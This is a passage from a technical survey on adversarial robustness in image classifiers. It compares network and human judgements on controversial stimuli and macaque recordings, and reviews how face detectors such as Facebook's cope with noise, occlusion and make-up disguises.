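If pixel norms are the problem, an obvious solution is to measure how different two images look. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) shows why this is needed with a photograph of a rose hip. Noise, motion blur and stronger colours can each change some pixel value by 240 of 255 levels and leave the rose hip recognisable, while another change of the same L-infinity size turns the picture into something else. Any limit on L-infinity size that allows the harmless changes therefore also allows the harmful one.

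The best-known perceptual distances compare the internal values that large vision networks compute for two images, and attackers can fool those networks too. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) tested DreamSim, a distance built from three networks and tuned on human judgements of similarity. DreamSim agreed with people 96.2% of the time about which of two images was more similar to a reference image. After an attack changed the reference image by at most 4/255, agreement fell to 0.5%.

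Croce's group then built a distance on an adversarially trained version of CLIP. It scored 95.0% on the same comparisons and 87.2% under attack. On a second collection, made of small patches with various distortions, attacks reduced its score from 74.7% to 29.2%. DreamSim scored 0.0% there, so this is a large improvement, but the new distance is still too fragile for a benchmark in which attackers would search for its mistakes. Its training also used an L-infinity budget of 4/255, so it still depends on the old assumption, though that assumption is usually safe at this size.

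Even a distance measure that perfectly matched human judgements of similarity could be misaligned with human labels. If a pineapple replaces the goldfinch in a photograph and the branches and sky stay the same, the result may look more like the original than a photograph of another goldfinch does.

Muthukumar and colleagues tackle class changes more directly. For a photograph x, they take the directions that lead to training photographs of other classes, and score a perturbation δ by how far it moves along any of them:

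threat(x, δ) = max over z of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / (½ ‖z − x‖₂)

Here z is a training photograph of another class and u is the direction from x to z, scaled to length 1. A score of 1 means the perturbation has covered half the distance to some z. On ImageNet, with 50 photographs per class, this measure separated most ordinary image damage from changes of class about as well as DreamSim, while the L-infinity norm could not separate them.

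But the class changes in that test replaced whole photographs, which makes them easy to detect. A perturbation of length 19 can score at most 19 divided by half the distance to the nearest z. If that distance is 130, which is typical of the ImageNet photographs that Gaziv and colleagues used, the score is at most 0.29. The pineapple would pass as harmless unless one of the chosen photographs from another class lay within 38 of the original. The measure therefore corrects the norm's tendency to reject harmless blur and noise, but it does little to catch small edits that change the object.

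### Budgets for each image and different training data

Another reply is to keep the norm but vary the budget for each image. Jacobsen and colleagues noticed in 2019 that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into one another than others, so a single budget will be too large for some images and too small for the rest. *A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications* (2025) describes two training methods that choose a budget for each image, one of which seeks the budget that maximises the image's distance from the network's decision boundary. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) replaces the fixed budget of 8/255 with budgets based on how confident the network is about each image compared with the others.

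These methods can improve training, but they set the budget from the network's boundary or confidence, while the missing quantity, ε*, depends on people. Confidence could even be misleading, since Borji's network was almost fully confident about pictures that people couldn't name. A separate budget for each image is also not enough, because the two errors in the bar example concern the same original "1".

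As a network grows more robust, people also become less likely to give attacked training images their original labels. The experiments on people suggested this, and *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) derives it in a simplified mathematical model.

Changing the training data addresses overly robust features more directly. Tramèr's group slightly rotated and shifted the training digits before adding the perturbation. This variety makes accidental regularities less reliable, and it became harder to train a network that was stable at large budgets, as expected if such stability means mislabelling some digits. The resulting networks matched people's labels for the altered digits more often, but those trained at large budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

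Rauter and colleagues trained a network on both kinds of adversarial example. Ten people labelled 500 of the automatically generated invariance-based images, and the researchers mixed these into ordinary adversarial training. The network then scored 79.0% on sensitivity-based attacks and matched human labels on 71.0% of the hand-made digits, compared with 88.9% and 57.9% for adversarial training alone. The average of the two scores rose only from 73.4% to 75.0%, because the loss in one kind of robustness offset most of the gain in the other. The human labels were essential, since accuracy on ordinary digits fell to 7.9% when the researchers instead retrained a standard network on labels assigned by the program.

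A similar problem occurs outside vision. *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (2026) studied networks that solve problems on graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. Training these networks to ignore additions that leave the answer unchanged can make them respond less to additions that change it. The paper suggests training on both kinds of addition, but has not tested whether the network would then respond properly to types of answer-changing addition not included in its training.

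## Images on which robust networks disagree, judged by people

The altered digits show that a perturbation budget can be a very poor guide to when people would relabel an image. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, proposed a test that doesn't use one. A controversial stimulus is an image that two networks place in different classes. The two can't both be right, so people's answers will always count against at least one of them.

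An adversarial example is a special case of disagreement, in which a network disagrees with the human label. Searching for such images directly would require people to label images at every step, but searching for images on which two networks disagree requires people's labels only at the end.

Golan's group scored an image x by the lower of two probabilities:

c(x) = min { p_A(a | x), p_B(b | x) }

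Here p_A(a | x) is the probability that network A gives to class a, and p_B(b | x) is the probability that network B gives to class b. The score is high only when both networks are confident. The researchers started from static and used gradient steps to raise a slightly longer version of this score. They did this for nine MNIST classifiers and seven CIFAR-10 classifiers, then asked people to rate how likely it was that each class was present. People could rate every class zero.

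When two standard networks disagreed, the images usually showed no recognizable object. When a standard network disagreed with an adversarially trained one, people tended to agree with the adversarially trained one. On CIFAR-10, the two adversarially trained networks predicted people's ratings better than the standard networks did, though not as well as people predicted one another's.

That is evidence that robust training moves a network closer to people. But people often couldn't recognise the images produced by setting two robust networks against each other. In *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, a Zuckerman Institute interview about a 2026 review of the method, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte described this outcome, in which one model classifies the image as a 3, the other classifies it as a 7, and both are wrong because people see neither. Such an image exposes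 a flaw in both networks but doesn't show where either network's boundary between lions and dogs lies.

### Searching an image generator

In November 2026, Itay Reznik, Moshe Sipper, Raz Lapid and Tal Golan published *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, which applied a version of the test to ImageNet networks. They searched among the outputs of BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet, so the pictures still looked roughly like objects.

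The four networks were two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, and two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-L. All were adversarially trained against perturbations of up to 4/255, and their accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%. For each picture, the researchers chose two networks and gave each a different target class. BigGAN generates a picture from 128 random numbers and a mixture of classes, so the researchers searched by adjusting those 128 numbers and two more that set the mix of the two target classes.

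If u is the list of 130 numbers, x(u) the resulting picture, f_θ and f_φ the two networks, and A and B their target classes, the search minimises

L(u) = −log f_θ(A | x(u)) − log f_φ(B | x(u))

Each term is 0 when a network gives its target a probability of 1 and grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. If both networks give their targets a probability of 0.9, the total is 0.21. If one gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, the total is 4.6, so a picture that works on only one network scores badly. The search tries 22 pictures at a time, shifts towards the better ones and repeats for up to 500 rounds. It never uses the networks' gradients, so misleading gradients don't protect a network against it.

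Four of the classes were animals (lion, golden retriever, tailed frog and indigo bird) and four were vehicles (race car, garbage truck, military plane and container ship). Eight classes give 56 ways to assign two different targets, and four networks form six pairs. For each combination, the researchers ran the search at least eight times and kept the three pictures with the highest value of Golan's simpler score, for a total of 1,008 pictures (6 × 56 × 3).

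Sixty people each judged 168 pictures online with no time limit, and every picture received ten judgements. They chose between the two target classes and marked each choice as certain, hesitating or guessing. Nobody told them that the two labels came from networks.

### Why the networks scored 50%

Each network matched people's choices about half the time on the pictures designed to make it disagree with another network: 51.3% for ResNet-101, 50.8% for ConvNeXt-L, 49.3% for Swin-L and 48.6% for ViT-B. A participant's choice matched the majority answer of the other nine people who saw the same picture 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

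The four network scores average 50%, as they would have whatever people answered, so the contrast is less damning than it looks. The two networks in a pair give opposite answers on every picture, and people must choose one of those answers. Each human answer therefore agrees with exactly one of the two networks, and their scores on the pictures they share add up to 100%. Each network was scored on 504 pictures across three pairs, so the four scores must average 50%.

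The average would also be 50% for excellent networks. Suppose two networks each disagreed with people on only one picture in a million, but on different ones. A search for pictures on which the networks disagree with each other would find those rare cases, and people would side with each network about half the time. So the 50% average doesn't show how often robust networks disagree with people.

The individual scores could still have differed. If Swin-L had divided the pictures as the average person does, it would have scored about 86%. Each of the other three would have scored 14% on the pictures it shared with Swin-L and an average of 50% on the rest, or 38% overall. Reznik's group checked this by simulating participants whose choices followed one network's outputs, and that network scored between 85.5% and 87.9%. In the real data, the most uneven pair split 57.9% to 42.1%, which was not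 significantly different from an even split, so none of the four networks reliably matched people better than the others.

The researchers also looked at just the pictures on which all ten people agreed, and found scores between 45.3% and 54.5%. They take this as a sign that the mismatch persists where human judgement is clear. But the scores had to average about 50% on these pictures too, because a unanimous human answer still matches one network and not the other. Scores on the answers people marked as certain had to average about 50% for the same reason.

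The experiment does establish that the errors exist. For each network, there are roughly 250 known pictures on which it preferred, often with great confidence, the label that most people rejected.

Those errors are clear only if people saw something definite in the pictures. As in the experiments with fooling images, participants had no button for "neither", and people can agree that a murky shape looks more like a frog than a race car without seeing a frog. Reznik and his colleagues describe some of the pictures as easy to recognise and others as ambiguous or hard to describe. When a participant was certain, most of the others gave the same answer about 93% of the time, so many of the pictures probably showed something definite.

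The 50% constraint does not apply to one of the measures, which ranks each person's answers by confidence, ranks the network's preferences by strength, and compares the two rankings. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Two opposed networks can both score above zero if each is more confident when people agree with it. The two convolutional networks scored only slightly above zero, at 0.10 and 0.15, while the two transformers were not reliably above zero.

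### Networks that took no part in the search

If a network was not used to make a picture, only its own decision boundaries limit how often it can agree with people, so it provides a better test of whether robust networks in general classify the pictures as people do. The researchers first scored each of the same four networks on the pictures made with the other three, then tested 17 other robust networks from RobustBench.

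| Who is compared | Pictures | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A participant and a network used to make the picture | 504 for each network | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| A participant and one of the same four networks, when not used | 504 for each network | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| A participant and one of the 17 other networks | 1,008 | 67.3% on average |
| Two of the 17 other networks | 1,008 | 67.2% on average |
| Two participants | 1,008 | 81.3% on average |

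A person chosen at random would predict another person's answers better than a robust network would, at 81.3% compared with 67.3%. The gap is 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.9 to 16.0. The 81.3% is a fairer standard for one network than the figure of about 86%, because a majority of nine people is more reliable than any single person.

The 17 networks agreed with one another on 67% of the pictures, no more often than they agreed with people, so they did not share a single alternative way of classifying the pictures. If about 87% of human answers match the majority, a network that agrees with individuals 67.3% of the time matches the majority on about 73% of the pictures. Two such networks with unrelated errors would agree on about 61% (0.73² + 0.27²). The higher observed rate suggests that the networks had some errors in common, or that the same pictures were hard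 for them, but much of each network's disagreement with people was specific to that network.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, found similar differences between individual networks using another method. They started with noise and adjusted it until a network's internal values matched those for a photograph. When they matched a late stage of a standard network, people named the resulting images at barely above chance, although the network still recognised them. Changes to training and architecture made such images easier for people to recognise, but never as easy as photographs. How well other networks recognised an image was a good predictor of how well people did, which suggests that each network is insensitive to some image differences that other networks and people detect.

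The 14-point gap still doesn't show how far robust networks usually are from people, because the search selected pictures that divide robust networks, and some of the 17 networks use the same architectures as the four in the search. Nobody searched for pictures that divide two people, and if someone could, other people might disagree about those pictures too. Reznik's group acknowledge that individual people may have hidden weaknesses of this kind, which are hard to find because an experimenter can't easily run the search on a person.

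Among the 17 networks, those with higher accuracy under attack did not agree with people more often. Size and clean accuracy made no clear difference either. With so few networks, though, a correlation would have to reach about 0.5 to be distinguishable from chance, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. The experiment shows that a gap between networks and people remains after robust training, but it included no standard networks, so it can't show whether the training narrowed that gap. The 2019 comparison remains the more direct evidence on that question.

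### Errors outside any budget

Because these pictures are not altered photographs, they have no original label and fit none of the four cells. They still count as errors under the error-region condition, which compares the machine's answer with the correct label of the picture as it stands. If people define that label, robust networks make mistakes on these pictures that people don't make.

Adversarial training at 4/255 constrains a network only near its training photographs. In a 224-by-224 picture, such a change has an L2 length of at most 6.1, while two unrelated photographs are typically about 130 apart. The training doesn't determine where the label should change between a photograph of a lion and one of a golden retriever, and a generator can produce pictures anywhere in that space. The dimension measurements had already suggested that robust networks assign far too many images to a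 class, but most of those samples looked like noise. In the pictures here, people see object-like shapes and largely agree on which label fits.

For the same reason, the experiment does not measure how networks behave inside the perturbation budget, so it neither supports nor undermines Swin-L's 62.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. A network could withstand every perturbation of up to 4/255 on every photograph and still disagree with people about these pictures.

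### Comparing networks with the macaque brain

If robust networks sorted images into classes as primates do, their internal values might also resemble activity in the primate visual system more closely. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2026), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, tested this with recordings from two macaques shown 3,200 pictures of objects in eight classes. The recordings covered 100 neurons in each animal, from IT cortex and V4, an earlier stage of the visual pathway.

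For each pair of classes, such as cars and planes, the researchers found the weighted sum of an animal's neural responses that best separates the two. This sum, the decision variable, measures how car-like or plane-like a picture is to that animal. They did the same with each network's last layer before its output. Then they correlated the decision variables of two observers across pictures of the same class. This correlation measures how far two observers agree on which cars look most like planes, even if both classify every car correctly.

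Noise in the recordings would make the observers look less alike than they are. To correct for it, the researchers split each observer's neurons or network units into halves, A1 and A2 for one observer and B1 and B2 for the other, and computed

ρ = (r_A1B1 · r_A1B2 · r_A2B1 · r_A2B2)^(1/4) / (r_A1A2 · r_B1B2)^(1/2)

where each r is the correlation between two halves. If halves from different observers correlate at 0.34 and halves from the same observer at 0.6, the corrected value is 0.57.

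| Observers | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| The two macaques | 0.57 |
| 43 standard networks and the macaques | 0.29 ± 0.05 |
| 9 adversarially trained networks and the macaques | 0.27 ± 0.02 |
| Adversarially trained networks with one another | 0.69 ± 0.09 |

Adversarial training did not bring the networks closer to the macaques. The drop from 0.29 to 0.27 is smaller than the spread among the standard networks, so it doesn't show that the training made them less similar. Among the standard networks, those more accurate on ImageNet resembled the macaques less, with a correlation of −0.70.

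Robust networks can be very similar on ordinary pictures and still differ on pictures found by a search for disagreement. The high similarity among them therefore does not necessarily conflict with the 67.2% agreement among the 17 networks in Reznik's experiment, since Qian and colleagues used pictures that nobody had chosen to divide networks. The methods also measure different things, because the macaque comparison fits a new dividing line to each network's last layer and ignores the boundary the network itself learned.

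The 0.57 comes from a single pair of animals, and another pair might have been less alike. Macaques may also have little reason to distinguish cars from planes. Qian's group warn against assuming that the result holds for people.

Behavioural evidence from people supports the same conclusion for ordinary networks. *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* measured whether two observers fail on the same pictures more often than their error rates alone would predict. People shared more errors with one another than with any of ten networks, but none of the networks was adversarially trained. Qian and colleagues criticise this measure because it falls when two observers differ in accuracy, even if they find the same pictures hard. In the macaque recordings, the measure was still higher between the two animals (0.22) than between networks and animals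 (0.13).

### Predicting neurons and controlling them

Other experiments on macaques do favour robust networks. In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) fitted a standard and a robust ResNet-50 to recordings from face-selective parts of IT cortex. Both predicted responses to new photographs about equally well. The researchers then used each network to alter ten photographs in graded steps intended to raise or lower activity at a chosen site.

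The correlation between intended and measured activity averaged 0.86 in one monkey and 0.71 in the other with the robust network's pictures, compared with 0.47 and 0.31 with the standard network's. The team also made controversial stimuli, for which one network predicted high activity and the other low. Only the robust network's predictions correlated positively with the neurons' actual activity.

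Two networks can predict a neuron equally well yet differ greatly in how well they control it. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to how little some features vary in photographs. Suppose a neuron responds only to feature 1, but the fitted model gives weight 1 to feature 1 and weight 2 to feature 2, a fine texture that varies a tenth as much from photograph to photograph. If the two features vary independently, the model's predictions still correlate with the neuron's responses at 0.98, because feature 2 changes so little. But an image altered to raise the model's prediction will mostly gain feature 2. A step of length 1 in that direction raises the prediction by 2.24 and the neuron's response by only 0.45.

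Adversarial training discourages a network from relying on such faint patterns, which may be why the robust network controlled the neurons better. It would also explain why the benefit could be missing from Qian's comparison, since the pictures there were not altered along those patterns. Brain scans of people fit this account. In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, changes too small for people to detect in a pilot test greatly altered the brain responses that standard networks predicted, but altered the predictions of robust networks much less. Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2025) report in *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy* that robust networks are also better at predicting responses across the human auditory cortex.

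Robust training seems to make a network respond more as primates do to small changes in a photograph, which fits the evidence that perturbations designed on robust networks alter what people see. It does much less to bring the network's boundaries between classes into line with people's. Reznik's group suggest that networks might do better if they also learned what images of each class look like, not just how to tell the classes apart. In the 2019 experiments, networks that learned this way gave the best overall predictions of people's ratings for both digits and small photographs, although some ordinary classifiers did better on unaltered images. This advantage has not yet been tested on ImageNet.

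## Ordinary image damage and Facebook's face detector

For nearly all the altered images described so far, researchers used a network to search for what to change. But blur, bad light and heavy compression also damage photographs when nobody is trying to fool a machine. In *Can we still avoid automatic face detection?*, Wilber, Shmatikov and Belongie (2016) damaged photographs of celebrities in eleven simple ways and uploaded them to Facebook to see when its software stopped finding the faces.

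### Finding a face and naming it

*Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (Dooley, Wei and colleagues, 2022) defines face detection as placing a rectangle around every face in a picture. Face recognition comes later and decides whose face it is. In the typical system that Wilber and colleagues describe, the software finds a face, locates points such as the eyes and nose, warps the face to a standard view, turns it into a list of numbers and compares these with stored faces. Wilber's group concentrated on detection because the later steps can't run without a detected face, whereas if only recognition fails, Facebook could still ask the uploader's friends to name the person.

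A traditional face detector slides a window over the picture at many positions and sizes, and decides each time whether the window contains a face. The Viola-Jones detector, the most widely used one until the mid-2010s, speeds this up with a cascade of 20 to 25 stages. Each stage compares light and dark areas, and the detector drops a window as soon as it fails a stage. Neural detectors score many candidate boxes in one pass, but they still decide whether each box contains a face.

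A detector can miss a face, or it can raise a false alarm by drawing a box where there is none. To count either error, researchers need a rule for when a box matches a face. They compare it with a box drawn by hand:

IoU = area where the two boxes overlap / area that the two boxes cover together

IoU stands for "intersection over union". A detection usually counts as correct if its IoU is above 0.5, but Wilber's group required only 0.1 because Facebook's boxes were looser than the hand-drawn ones. A box three times as wide and three times as high as the face would pass, with an IoU of 1/9, or about 0.11. Their figures therefore show whether Facebook detected a face, but give little information about how precisely it placed the box.

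In the four-cell scheme, the original label is now "there is a face here". The machine-only region therefore contains faces that only the detector misses, and the human-only region contains faces that only people miss.

The scheme does not cover a detector's false alarms on unaltered pictures, but people make some of the same mistakes. In *Faces in Places* ('t Hart, Abresch and Einhäuser, 2011), participants saw pairs of patches from everyday films for 20 milliseconds and had to look towards the face. They were more likely to mistake a patch for a face if it had also fooled the Viola-Jones detector. These patches may not fool anyone who has longer to look.

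### Eleven kinds of damage

Facebook gave app developers test accounts that ran the same face detection as real ones. Wilber's group used them to upload more than 19,000 pictures, made by applying each kind of damage at increasing strength to 100 photographs from PubFig, a collection of celebrity pictures. Facebook found the face in 97 of the 100 undamaged photographs, and two of the three misses came from errors in PubFig's bounding boxes.

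The table shows how often Facebook's detector found the face at the strongest setting of each kind of damage. The columns are based on the researchers' own ratings of how badly each kind degraded the picture.

| | Low or medium degradation | High degradation |
|---|---|---|
| **Facebook finds most faces** | No damage (97%) | Darkening (94%) |
| **Facebook misses most faces** | Low: JPEG compression (17%), noise (22%), blur around the eyes (30%). Medium: white bar over the eyes (2%), black bar over the eyes (21%), blur (37%) | Black spots (1%), rotation (1%), warping (1%), swirling (34%) |

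If the ratings matched what people can see, the lower left cell would be the machine-only region and the upper right the human-only region. The 22% for noise comes from 100 photographs, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 15% to 31%. That makes the ranking of noise, compression and the black bar unreliable, but all three are clearly far from 97%.

The noise was strong, with a standard deviation of 50 brightness levels. On a 224-by-224 picture, that would give it an L2 length of about 76, two and a half times the largest budget that Gaziv and colleagues focused on. Wilber's group write that people still have little trouble finding the faces. Fooling the detector required no search, but the change had to be much larger than an optimised perturbation.

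A white bar over the eyes hid nearly every face from the detector, while a black bar of the same shape left about a fifth detectable. The researchers suggest that detectors look for the dark shadows around the eyes, which a black bar partly imitates and a white one removes.

Darkening had the opposite effect, because people struggle to find faces in pictures that are almost black. Many detection systems first correct a picture's contrast. For example, dividing every pixel value by 20 squeezes 256 brightness levels into about 13. A program can multiply the values back up and recover a coarse picture, but a person looking at the screen sees almost nothing. Unlike with the redrawn digits, the people are wrong here, because the face is still in the file and would reappear if they brightened it.

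The study's main weakness is that the researchers rated the degradation themselves and never measured how often people found the faces. Their three grades also seem to describe how bad the picture looks rather than how hard the face is to find. They rated rotation as high degradation, yet people with time to look can easily see a sideways face. In the table, they also rated black spots as high degradation at the strongest setting, but in the text they reported that small, sharp spots over 40% of the face hid almost all faces from Facebook while people could still see the faces reasonably well. The lower right cell may therefore contain many pictures that fooled only the machine.

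### Scarves, glasses and hats

A person who wants to avoid detection usually can't control what happens to the photograph, so Wilber's group also tested things people wear, using two existing collections.

| Collection | What people wore | Pictures | Faces found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARFace | Nothing over the face | 417 | 99.5% |
| ARFace | Sunglasses | 417 | 96.4% |
| ARFace | Scarf | 417 | 88.0% |
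| UMB-DB | Nothing over the face | 883 | 99.8% |
| UMB-DB | Hat | 183 | 94.5% |
| UMB-DB | Hair over the face | 33 | 90.9% |
| UMB-DB | Scarf | 151 | 57.0% |

The scarves in ARFace mostly cover the mouth, while those in UMB-DB usually cover the nose as well. People in the UMB-DB scarf pictures also closed their eyes more often, so covering the nose may not explain the whole difference.

Facebook's detector found 97.8% of the 1,345 faces in a third collection, which was built to contain partly hidden faces. It found only 61.9% of those with a covered nose tip, though anything that covers the nose tip tends to cover much of the rest of the face. Everyday obstructions therefore hid far fewer faces than black spots did. One likely reason is that developers train detectors on photographs of people in hats and glasses, and rarely on spotted faces.

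### How much of a face people need

*Perceptual Annotation* (Scheirer, Anthony and colleagues, 2014) had already collected the missing human measurements for partly hidden faces. In a test called "Face in the Branches", participants saw three pictures side by side for 450 or 900 milliseconds and pressed a key to say which one contained a face. The researchers hid most of each face behind either noise or a texture that imitated the local statistics of faces. They used only faces that Picasa, Google's photo program, could find when they were uncovered.

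Someone who guesses among three pictures is right a third of the time, so the researchers rescaled the scores to make guessing count as zero:

adjusted score = (share correct − 1/3) / (2/3)

With noise backgrounds, people were nearly perfect when 40% of the face was visible. Textured backgrounds made the task harder. Picasa and a detector from face.com, a company Facebook had recently bought, found almost no faces at the visibility levels where people were nearly perfect. Wilber and colleagues report that people detected 60% of faces with only a quarter of the face visible, while Picasa needed 60% of the face visible for similar accuracy.

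Part of this gap comes from the difference between the tasks. An adjusted score of 60% means that people picked the right picture 73% of the time, and a faint hint is enough to favour one picture over two others. A detector has to give a yes-or-no answer and avoid false alarms. If the noise in people's judgements is normally distributed, someone who scores 73% on three pictures would find only about 17% of the faces in a yes-or-no test with a 1% false-alarm rate. But this can't explain the whole gap, because the programs also failed where people almost never did. The time limit had the opposite effect, since it put people at a disadvantage.

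Given these results, most of the pictures in which Facebook's detector missed a face covered by small spots very probably fool only the machine. The spots covered 40% of the face and left 60% visible, well above the level at which people were nearly perfect at finding faces in noise, although the two studies hid faces in different ways. There is no comparable measurement for the noisy or compressed photographs, or for how often people miss a face in the darkened ones.

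### Training a detector on human difficulty

Scheirer's group also used people's errors to improve a detector. They wanted it to learn more from faces that people find easily than from faces that people also miss. Because the "Branches" pictures are a narrow sample, they ran a second test with 4,461 photographed faces that Picasa had missed. Participants saw a grey patch for 50 milliseconds and said whether it was a face. Over seven and a half weeks, 3,250 people gave 337,932 answers.

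The detector was a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes while trying to leave a wide margin between them. Let f(x) be its score for patch x and let y be +1 for a face and −1 for anything else. The product z = y · f(x) is positive when the answer is right, and at least 1 when the patch also lies outside the margin. Ordinary training minimises a loss of

max(0, 1 − z)

and the human-weighted version adds a penalty for patches with z below 1:

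max(0, 1 − z + c)

The number c comes from people's answers to that patch. If c is the share of people who answered correctly, a patch with z = 0.5 has a loss of 1.45 when 95% got it right and 0.90 when only 40% did. Without the penalty, the loss would be 0.5 in both cases. Patches without human answers received no penalty.

The new loss gave higher accuracy than the ordinary one in every comparison using the same training pictures. In the full system, a Viola-Jones detector with relaxed settings proposed many windows, and the new classifier filtered them. This system achieved the best published results at the time on FDDB, a collection of 5,171 faces in everyday photographs.

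It is less clear how much the pattern of human difficulty contributed. Response times worked about as well as accuracy, and the researchers did not compare these penalties with ones assigned at random. Other groups later applied the idea to neural networks. *Measuring Human Perception to Improve Open Set Recognition* (2022) describes a group that used people's reaction times to train a network to read historical handwriting. The paper also uses a similar loss function to help a network handle classes absent from its training data.

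### Make-up designed for one detector

In 2010, for a master's thesis at New York University, the artist Adam Harvey designed make-up and hairstyles to stop the Viola-Jones detector from finding a face. The aim, according to the project page, *CV Dazzle*, was faces "visible to humans but invisible to machines".

Harvey first used an evolutionary search, like the one that produced the fooling images, to find the faces that the detector responds to best. These faces had dark areas around the eyes, left-right symmetry, a steady bridge of the nose and a shadow beneath it. The make-up reversed some of these light and dark areas, and hair covered the bridge of the nose or one eye. Harvey tested five looks on four versions of the detector, three for front views and one for profiles. The looks blocked detection in 19 of the 20 combinations, but the test used posed, evenly lit still photographs, like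 passport photos.

An early article, DIS Magazine's *How to Hide from Machines*, reports that the designers also tested the looks successfully against Facebook. By 2016 the looks were no longer reliable there. Wilber's group found that Facebook could detect the face in an example they chose, and also a face behind a "privacy visor" with infrared lights. Facebook still missed some disguised faces, but the researchers did not report how many. They point out that a few successful detections are enough to start building a model of someone's face, and that striking make-up makes the wearer easier for people to remember.

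Harvey now advises against using the first five looks because face recognition systems have moved to neural detectors. In 2020, Harvey published two new looks for those detectors. Harvey's HyperFace pattern, from 2015, took the opposite approach and filled a fabric with shapes that the Viola-Jones detector wrongly classified as faces. The pattern worked as a decoy, but Harvey no longer considers it useful as camouflage either.

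### How newer detectors cope

The 2016 figures describe a detector that is now ten years old. In 2022, Dooley and colleagues ran a much larger test on detectors from Amazon, Microsoft and Google and on three academic ones. They damaged each of 66,662 photographs in 15 ways at five strengths, which produced about 5 million pictures.

The kind of damage that caused the detectors the most trouble depended on the image collection. In one collection of cropped faces, five of the six detectors did worst with noise and best with changes in brightness, much as Facebook's had. In two other collections, they did worst with a blur that imitates zooming. All six were less stable on darker-skinned faces and on older people, and five were less stable on dimly lit faces.

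Dooley's group called robustness generally poor, but they used a much stricter test than Wilber's. They compared the boxes each detector drew on a damaged picture with those it had drawn on the undamaged one, and averaged its scores over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. A detector could therefore lose points for shifting its box slightly, even if it still found the face.

Nobody seems to have repeated the Facebook experiment with the face detectors of 2025 and 2026. The closest recent evidence on noise and similar damage comes from general object detectors. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) tested four current detectors and found that all four lost accuracy steadily as the damage grew.

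Most of the direct evidence on hidden faces and darkness uses average precision, which reflects both false detections and missed faces. Precision is the share of a detector's boxes that contain a face, and recall is the share of faces it finds. Average precision is the mean precision as the detector becomes less strict and recall rises, so a perfect score is 1. The image collections in the table differ, so only large differences between their scores are meaningful.

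| Pictures | Detector | Average precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborns in hospital | Three general detectors | 0.54 to 0.85 | – |
| Newborns in hospital | InfantFace, trained on such pictures | 0.96 | – |
| Crowded classrooms | Five sizes of YOLOv8, trained on such pictures | 0.94 to 0.97 | 89% to 97% |
| Real scenes in the dark | TOOD, trained on such pictures | 0.57 | 81% |
| Real scenes in the dark | TOOD with the FRBNet module | 0.65 | 83% |

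The newborn results come from *InfantFace* (Bin-Obaid, Cobo and colleagues, 2026). In the hospital pictures, feeding tubes, tape and goggles often cover the babies' faces, and the light is often poor. The three general detectors scored 0.98 or more on three collections of ordinary photographs but only 0.77 to 0.87 on a fourth, CelebA, where one of them did slightly worse than on the newborns. The hospital pictures are therefore harder than most ordinary ones, but not all. Covered faces are probably only part of the reason for the low scores, because the detectors date from 2016 to 2021 and newborns look different from the people in their training pictures.

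Training detectors on pictures with varied light and partly covered faces removes much of the problem. In *Towards Robust Classroom Attendance*, Trivedi, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on classroom pictures of this kind, and the largest two missed only about 3% of faces. Such gains may not carry over to new settings. Bin-Obaid's group cite an earlier detector for newborns whose accuracy fell from 99% to 62.7% on infants from another dataset. *Making Machine Learning Accessible for Developmental Science* compared 13 detectors on video from cameras worn by small children and found that performance varied substantially.

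Darkness is still the harder problem. *FRBNet* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) added to the detector TOOD a module that separates a scene's structure from its lighting. The resulting detector set a new record on DarkFace, a collection of photographs taken in low light, but still missed 17% of the faces. Facebook's detector scored 94% on well-lit photographs that Wilber's group had darkened, and the group concluded that it has little trouble in low light. But at night, a camera that receives a hundredth of the light records a picture about ten times noisier relative to its brightness, and street lamps and headlights make the lighting uneven. Facebook's detector coped well with dark pixel values and badly with noise, so it might have done poorly on photographs taken at night.

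*AegisBench* (2026) tested three detectors that search for people from the air, using a more realistic model of low light. The detectors lost at most 11% of their recall in rain and all of it in the dark.

Brightening a dark photograph before detection helps somewhat. *Rethinking Low-Light Image Enhancement* (2026) reports that its method let YOLOv8, a recent detector, find more faces in dark areas, though the detector still had difficulty placing the boxes precisely. Removing the noise as well can make detection worse. *Self-DACE++* (2026) reports that heavy smoothing also removes fine detail that a detector needs.

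In such collections, people decide where the faces are, so nearly every missed face is one that people could see, at least with time and perhaps a brighter copy. The misses therefore belong mostly in the machine-only region. But these tests can't reveal a human-only region, because if a detector finds a face that no annotator could see, the benchmark counts it as a false alarm. The researchers could identify Facebook's success on darkened pictures only because they knew where the faces were before they darkened them.

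## Optimised attacks on neural face detectors

In the Facebook experiment, hiding most faces took strong random noise, with a standard deviation of 50 brightness levels. An attacker who can use a detector's gradients can succeed with much smaller changes. In a recent test, optimised changes of at most 8 levels ruined the results of five neural detectors, while random noise had almost no effect on them. No study of these attacks seems to have asked a panel of viewers whether the faces were still visible, so what people see in such pictures is less certain. Researchers mostly checked the pictures by eye or relied on the small size of the change.

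### Why detectors seemed harder to fool

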